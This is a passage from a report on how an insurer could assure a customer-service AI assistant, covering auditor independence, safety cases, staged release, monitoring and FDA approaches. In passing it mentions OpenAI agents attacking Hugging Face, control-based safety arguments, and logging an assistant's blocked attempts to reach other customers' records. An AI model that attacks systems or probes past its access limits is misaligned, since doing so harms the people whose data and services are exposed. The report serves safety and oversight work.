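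*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues more broadly for outside checks. It supports letting AI companies design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the technical expertise, provided that they disclose their evidence and public bodies can verify it. The report is about California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, but its reasoning also applies to the insurer. Policyholders can't inspect the insurer's test, so without an outside check they would have to trust the result it reports.

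The sceptics and the defenders are partly discussing different claims. The institute doubted that evaluations could give confident assurance that a system is "safe", and most of the evaluators who spoke to NPR work on models with an enormous range of uses. The insurer wants to support a much narrower claim about one kind of error in one application. The sceptics' arguments are little reason to abandon that claim, but they are good reasons not to call the whole assistant safe.

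An auditor can also use existing methods to check whether the insurer tested the checkpoint it released, kept the test questions out of the training data, fixed the size of the test beforehand and counted every failure. The auditor can verify these things because they are facts about the past. If the insurer had run the test three times and reported only the best result, no statistical method could detect this from the published figures, but an auditor with access to the logs could.

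### Who pays the auditor?

AI companies usually choose and hire the outside evaluators of their models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators had told her they need to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the arrangement to the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

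An insurer can get a favourable audit by hiring several auditors, even if all of them are honest. Suppose its assistant's error rate is exactly at the permitted limit, so it has a 5% chance of passing a valid test. If five auditors each test it on a separate sample, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass it. The insurer could then publish a favourable report and withhold the others.

Evaluators may also depend on a company that pays them no fee. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as the agents under investigation. METR has disclosed that free access and its work with unreleased models encourage it to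 stay on good terms with AI companies. It says it takes no other payment from them and controls its own research methods.

An evaluator's other business with a developer can also create a conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR notes that Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. Close access should help evaluators find problems they would miss with less access, but a firm that earns money when a product sells has a reason to understate those problems.

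California's laws address the most obvious conflicts of interest. AB 1405 bars registered auditors from evaluating their own work, and it bars people conducting an audit from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. Someone who played an important role in what is being audited must wait 12 months after leaving the company before auditing it. Under the criteria in SB 813, verification organisations may charge market rates, but their fees may not depend on the result. These rules prevent a company from paying for a pass, but an auditor that often fails its clients may still lose business to a more lenient one.

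Siegel-Singh therefore proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel behind California's November recommendations suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. The state would also license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or skill. If the state assigned auditors, a company could not shop around by replacing one whose findings it disliked.

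Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because a law requires it. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary tests that companies run for show, which she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent. Both problems are plausible, and publishing full results would help with each. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to do this so that others can judge the quality of their work.

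The insurer can't set up a pooled fund, but it can make shopping for a favorable report harder. Before the test, it could announce which firm it has hired and promise to publish the whole report, even if the result is a failure. It could pay the full fee in advance and let the tester draw the questions. The insurer's own claims handlers might grade leniently, so the tester could have independent insurance specialists regrade a random sample of the replies.

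### The scheme that best fits the insurer's claim

None of these schemes attests to the claim the insurer wants to make, that the assistant misstates the cover in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. BSI's performance assessment comes closest because it tests whether the finished application answers correctly. But its report describes results and areas for improvement, so the insurer would have to agree the exact terms of its claim, including the size of the test and the number of errors allowed, with BSI or another competent tester.

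An ISO/IEC 42001 audit of the insurer's management system could help keep the claim up to date. It could check that the insurer records every change to its checkpoint, instructions and policy documents, and that someone is responsible for withdrawing the claim when one of them changes. Without this procedure, an engineer might update the instructions in the second month and leave a lapsed certificate on the website for the remaining four months.

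BSI's risk-management assessment could examine whether the insurer has identified the risk of data leaks and limited the assistant to the logged-in customer's records. Security specialists would still have to test whether the limit works. None of the schemes offers a ready-made way to show that the assistant gives dangerous advice to people in distress rarely enough.

The insurer itself would probably sign the claim about cover, as a supplier's declaration, and attach the outside tester's report. It should ask the tester to list everything it could not check, as AB 1405 requires for covered audits in California. A policyholder or regulator could then see, for instance, whether the tester had been unable to examine the retrieval software.

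## What can an organisation rely on besides a pre-release test?

The insurer can gather good test evidence about wrong statements on cover, weaker evidence about dangerous advice and very little about data leaks. It can partly compensate for the gaps in this evidence with a written argument for the release, a gradual launch, monitoring, limits on what the assistant may do and a plan for handling changes.

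### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aerospace, nuclear and car companies used safety cases before AI developers did.

The argument starts with a top claim, such as "this assistant is safe enough to answer policyholders on our website". The writer splits it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. The writer also lists the doubts that would defeat each step, called defeaters. Some concern the evidence itself, such as whether the graders missed errors. Others concern whether the evidence supports the claim. For example, the graders may have marked every answer correctly, but the questions may have come from people unlike next year's customers.

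*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters (doubts that could undermine the argument) for one AI safety case. The drafters withdrew one step because it lacked evidence and left some other doubts open. They treat an open doubt as a sign of where the case needs more evidence or argument, not as proof that it will fail.

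Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first three also apply to smaller risks like the insurer's. The insurer could argue that the database can't return another customer's record, that a filter would block the record if it did, and that the model would refuse to pass it on. Using several arguments makes the case stronger, because if a fault in the database permissions invalidated the first, the filter might still prevent the leak.

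On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on its most capable models continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this training, not the use of the finished model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review to move from research to employee use and then to public release.

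This is good evidence that a leading developer doesn't consider tests sufficient, but it doesn't give the insurer a template. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also doesn't cover companies that build products on other firms' models. The insurer's task is easier in some ways, because the insurer knows who will use the assistant, for what, and with which permissions.

### A safety case for the insurer

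The insurer's top claim might be that the assistant named in its certificate is safe enough to answer home and motor policyholders on the website for six months. The results in this table are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubts that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misstates the cover in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations | No wrong answers to 3,000 fresh questions from real letters | Customers may ask a machine different things; claims handlers may have missed errors |
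| It can't give one customer's details to another | The database returns only the logged-in customer's records, and security specialists failed to get round this | The model may have memorised details from its training letters; a thief may log in with a stolen password |
| People in distress reach a trained person and get no dangerous advice | A filter passed 270 of 300 test messages to staff | Staff invented the messages, so real ones may be harder to recognise |
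| The insurer will notice a failure and stop the assistant quickly | Staff review conversations daily, and switched the assistant off within ten minutes in a rehearsal | Reviewers may overlook failures that customers never report |

**The weakest step is the claim about people in distress.** If the filter catches 90% of such conversations and there are 20 a day, the assistant will handle two a day on its own. If it gives dangerous advice in one in 100 of those, that is about seven cases a year. Both rates come from invented messages, and they probably aren't independent, because the filter is most likely to miss people whose distress is least obvious, and the assistant may handle those conversations worst.

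The insurer could strengthen this step by passing on every conversation about a fire, a death or a serious injury, whatever its wording. This would take more staff time and would still miss a man who is thinking of suicide but asks only how to cancel his policy. The insurer should record this doubt as unresolved in the document, so that whoever approves the release will see it.

### Releasing in stages

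In a staged release, an organisation gives the assistant to a few people before everyone else. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. When the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks, new kinds of failure appeared that its existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access.

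The insurer can start with a silent trial, which doesn't expose customers to the assistant's answers. The assistant drafts replies to live questions, clerks answer the customers as usual, and reviewers compare the two sets of replies. According to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is considering a similar option for generative AI, in which a company might run a device without letting its output affect patients' care. A silent trial uses real questions, as deployment simulation does, but it can't show how customers respond to the assistant's answers. The insurer could test that with employees who hold its policies, and then in 1% of customers' conversations, or 100 a day, with staff reading every one.

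If the assistant misstates the cover in 0.1% of conversations, a trial of 1,000 reviewed conversations has a 63% chance of revealing at least one such failure, and a trial of 3,000 has a 95% chance. At 100 conversations a day, these trials take 10 and 30 days.

The insurer should write its stopping rule before the trial starts. The rule might end the trial immediately after any data leak or dangerous advice, or after the fifth wrong statement about cover in 3,000 conversations. The table shows how often the five-error limit would end the trial, assuming reviewers catch every error.

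| True rate of wrong statements | Chance that the trial stops |
|---|---|
| 0.05% (half the limit) | 2% |
| 0.1% (the limit) | 18% |
| 0.2% | 71% |
| 0.3% | 95% |
| 0.5% | Over 99% |

The rule rarely stops a good assistant and nearly always stops a very bad one. But an assistant with twice the permitted error rate completes the trial 29% of the time, so completing it isn't enough to justify the certificate. Reviewers also have to keep up, because a week's backlog would let 700 more conversations take place before anyone read them.

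Policyholders bear most of the harm during the trial, while the insurer gets most of the savings. At an error rate of 0.5%, the trial would typically stop after about 1,000 conversations, by which time five customers would have received wrong answers. The insurer should tell participants that they are in a trial, offer them a clerk instead, and contact anyone who received a wrong answer. It could also promise to honour what the assistant told them, so that a customer wrongly told that her burst pipe is covered would still be paid. That would transfer much of the cost to the insurer, but it could not undo a leak or an injury. Leaving out vulnerable customers would protect them during the trial, but the insurer would learn nothing about how the assistant treats them.

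### Monitoring after release

Once the assistant handles all 10,000 conversations a day, staff can read only a sample. If they read a random 1%, each failure has a 1% chance of being read. About 299 failures will happen before there is a 95% chance that staff have seen at least one. The number is the same for any failure rate, though more common failures reach it sooner.

| Conversations read each day | Failures before a 95% chance of seeing one | Staff time at two minutes each |
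|---|---|---|
| 100 | 299 | 3 hours |
| 500 | 59 | 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 29 | 33 hours |

An automatic grader can check every conversation and pass the suspicious ones to staff. With a specificity of 98%, it would raise about 200 false alarms a day, which one clerk could read in under seven hours. The insurer still needs the random sample to find failures the grader misses. The insurer should also read every conversation it can identify as involving someone in distress, since there are only about 20 a day.

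Complaints cost less to collect but are an unrepresentative sample of the assistant's errors. A customer wrongly told that his policy excludes burst pipes may pay the plumber himself and never complain. A customer wrongly told that he is covered will find out only when he claims. A person whose address the assistant gave to somebody else may never find out. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA acknowledges a similar problem with medical devices in its discussion paper, which notes that some users can't recognise an incorrect output and may rely on it to their detriment. The insurer can find some of these unreported errors by checking each rejected claim against what the assistant had told that customer.

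Someone other than the assistant's developers should judge the conversations. Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety* describes "assurance evaluations", in which a group outside the development team does the testing and passes only general findings back to the developers. It also suggests building test sets from product logs. The insurer could give engineers half of the failures it finds for training the next checkpoint and withhold the other half for later tests.

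### The limits of human review

An organisation can have a person approve every reply before it goes out, which looks like the safest arrangement. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two medical tools that work this way, from Cognita and Aidoc, which draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. In 2026 the FDA gave both tools a status meant to help promising devices through development and review, but this status is not approval for sale.

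If the insurer spent two minutes checking each of its 10,000 daily replies, the work would take 333 hours a day, and it would need about 44 clerks working seven and a half hours each. It would be under pressure to spend only ten seconds on each reply, which isn't enough to check the policy wording.

Reviewers also get little practice at catching errors when errors are rare. If one reply in 1,000 is wrong, a clerk who reads 200 a day will see an error about once a week. People who keep getting correct suggestions from a machine tend to stop checking them, which psychologists call automation bias. The most dangerous replies are fluent and plausible, so a tired clerk is especially likely to approve them.

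The insurer can measure how well clerks catch errors by planting some. If supervisors add 50 wrong drafts to the queue over a month and clerks catch 40, the clerks' sensitivity is about 80%. The insurer should use a figure like this in its safety case, because "a person checks every reply" doesn't show how many errors get through. Supervisors have to remove any planted errors that clerks miss before the drafts reach customers.

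### Limits on what the assistant may do

Permissions can prevent some failures even when nobody notices the assistant's mistake. The insurer could let the assistant read records but not change them, explain a policy but not approve a claim, and give a customer's address only to staff. It could also lock an account after several requests for other people's data.

The FDA is considering a risk framework based on similar reasoning. According to Mondaq, it would rate a device by its autonomy and the harm an incorrect output could cause, with outputs ranging from a health risk score to prescribing medication without human approval. On such a scale, an insurance assistant that tells a customer her policy excess would need less evidence than one that rejects her claim.

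Disclaimers are a weaker limit. The agency is asking whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes a device's advice to a patient any less directive. The insurer should be equally doubtful of a line telling customers to check their policy, since many use the assistant to avoid reading the policy.

### How long an assessment stays valid

A test result goes out of date when the application, its users or the facts change, which can happen the day after the test.

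- **Provider updates.** When the supplier of a rented filter updates it, the insurer should test the new version before using it, or at once if it learns of the update too late.
- **New documents.** Besides testing the changed terms, the insurer needs a smaller check that the assistant still answers other questions correctly.
- **New users.** If the insurer starts selling policies to landlords, the assistant will get questions that were absent from the original sample. The old result still applies to existing customers, but not to landlords.
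- **Another round of fine-tuning.** The insurer has to repeat all the tests.

The insurer also needs a fixed review date for gradual changes that nobody records, such as the shifts in failure rates that Williams and colleagues found within single deployments. OpenAI combines scheduled reviews with reviews prompted by specific changes for its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Under EU rules, it commits to checking at least every six months whether its safety reports need updating, and it must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk.

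Six months is a reasonable maximum age for the insurer's test results, but the figure is a convention. Nobody has shown that results become unreliable at that point.

### Approving changes in advance

If every change needed a new certificate, the insurer might put off useful corrections. The FDA has a procedure that avoids this for medical devices. Under a 2022 US law, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

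The insurer could write a similar plan and have its risk committee or outside tester approve it. The plan might allow new editions of existing policies if the assistant answers 299 fresh questions about the changed terms without an error. Passing would put an upper bound of 1% on the error rate for those questions. If they come up in 5% of conversations, errors on them would add at most 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. That is half of the permitted 0.1%, so the insurer could use the plan only if its original test had left that much room below the limit.

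Repeated approvals carry the same risk as testing several checkpoints. If 12 updates all fall just short of the standard and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. The plan should therefore limit the number of updates before a full retest and require staff to keep the previous version ready to restore.

A plan could even cover another round of fine-tuning, but it would have to require repeating nearly the whole assessment, so the insurer would save paperwork but little testing. A plan can't cover changes that nobody can describe beforehand, such as a supplier's surprise update.

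Unexpected updates are one reason the FDA is reconsidering its approach to generative AI. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq lists the parts that may change after release, including the underlying model, prompts, retrieval and guardrails. The FDA may also want monitoring to cover the foundation model beneath the manufacturer's own model, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

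The FDA suggests a "competency assessment" before release, loosely inspired by how physicians train and qualify. It would combine benchmarks with confirmation in clinical use. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. That could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but patients would also bear more of the risk.

The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it sets no requirements. The comment period ended on 19 October. In November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance.

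### Objections to safety cases and monitoring

A safety case can become a justification for a decision managers have already made. If the insurer has announced a launch date, the employee writing the case knows what it is supposed to conclude. This has happened in older industries. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

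OpenAI's guidelines include some protection against this. According to 卜's Chinese press report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member looks for flaws in the case, writes a dissent and estimates the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. If a problem is discovered that might invalidate the case, it triggers plans to pause all affected training.

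These people all work for the company that wants to train the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) would extend the veto to the board and technical staff. He welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, and he worries about enumerating risks. A list can omit the risk that matters most. That worry matters less for an assistant with a narrow job and few permissions, but the insurer's list could still be incomplete.

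The insurer could pay an outsider to write the case against launching and let its risk committee veto the launch. Most importantly, it should record before testing which results would cancel the launch, because a safety case that no result could overturn is only an argument for launching.

Monitoring is weak in a different way, because it usually detects harm after someone has suffered it. A staged release limits the number of people affected, and fast review shortens the delay, but neither helps the first victim. To catch problems earlier, the insurer can also monitor failed attempts. thezvi wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Similarly, the insurer could log each time the database refuses the assistant's request for another customer's record. If refusals rose from two a day to 40 after an update, staff could withdraw the update before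 any data leaked.

Some failures give no such warning. The insurer can reasonably rely on monitoring to catch wrong statements about cover, because it can then correct the answer and compensate the customer. It can't take back an address once it has leaked, so a plan to detect leaks doesn't justify releasing an assistant that can cause them.
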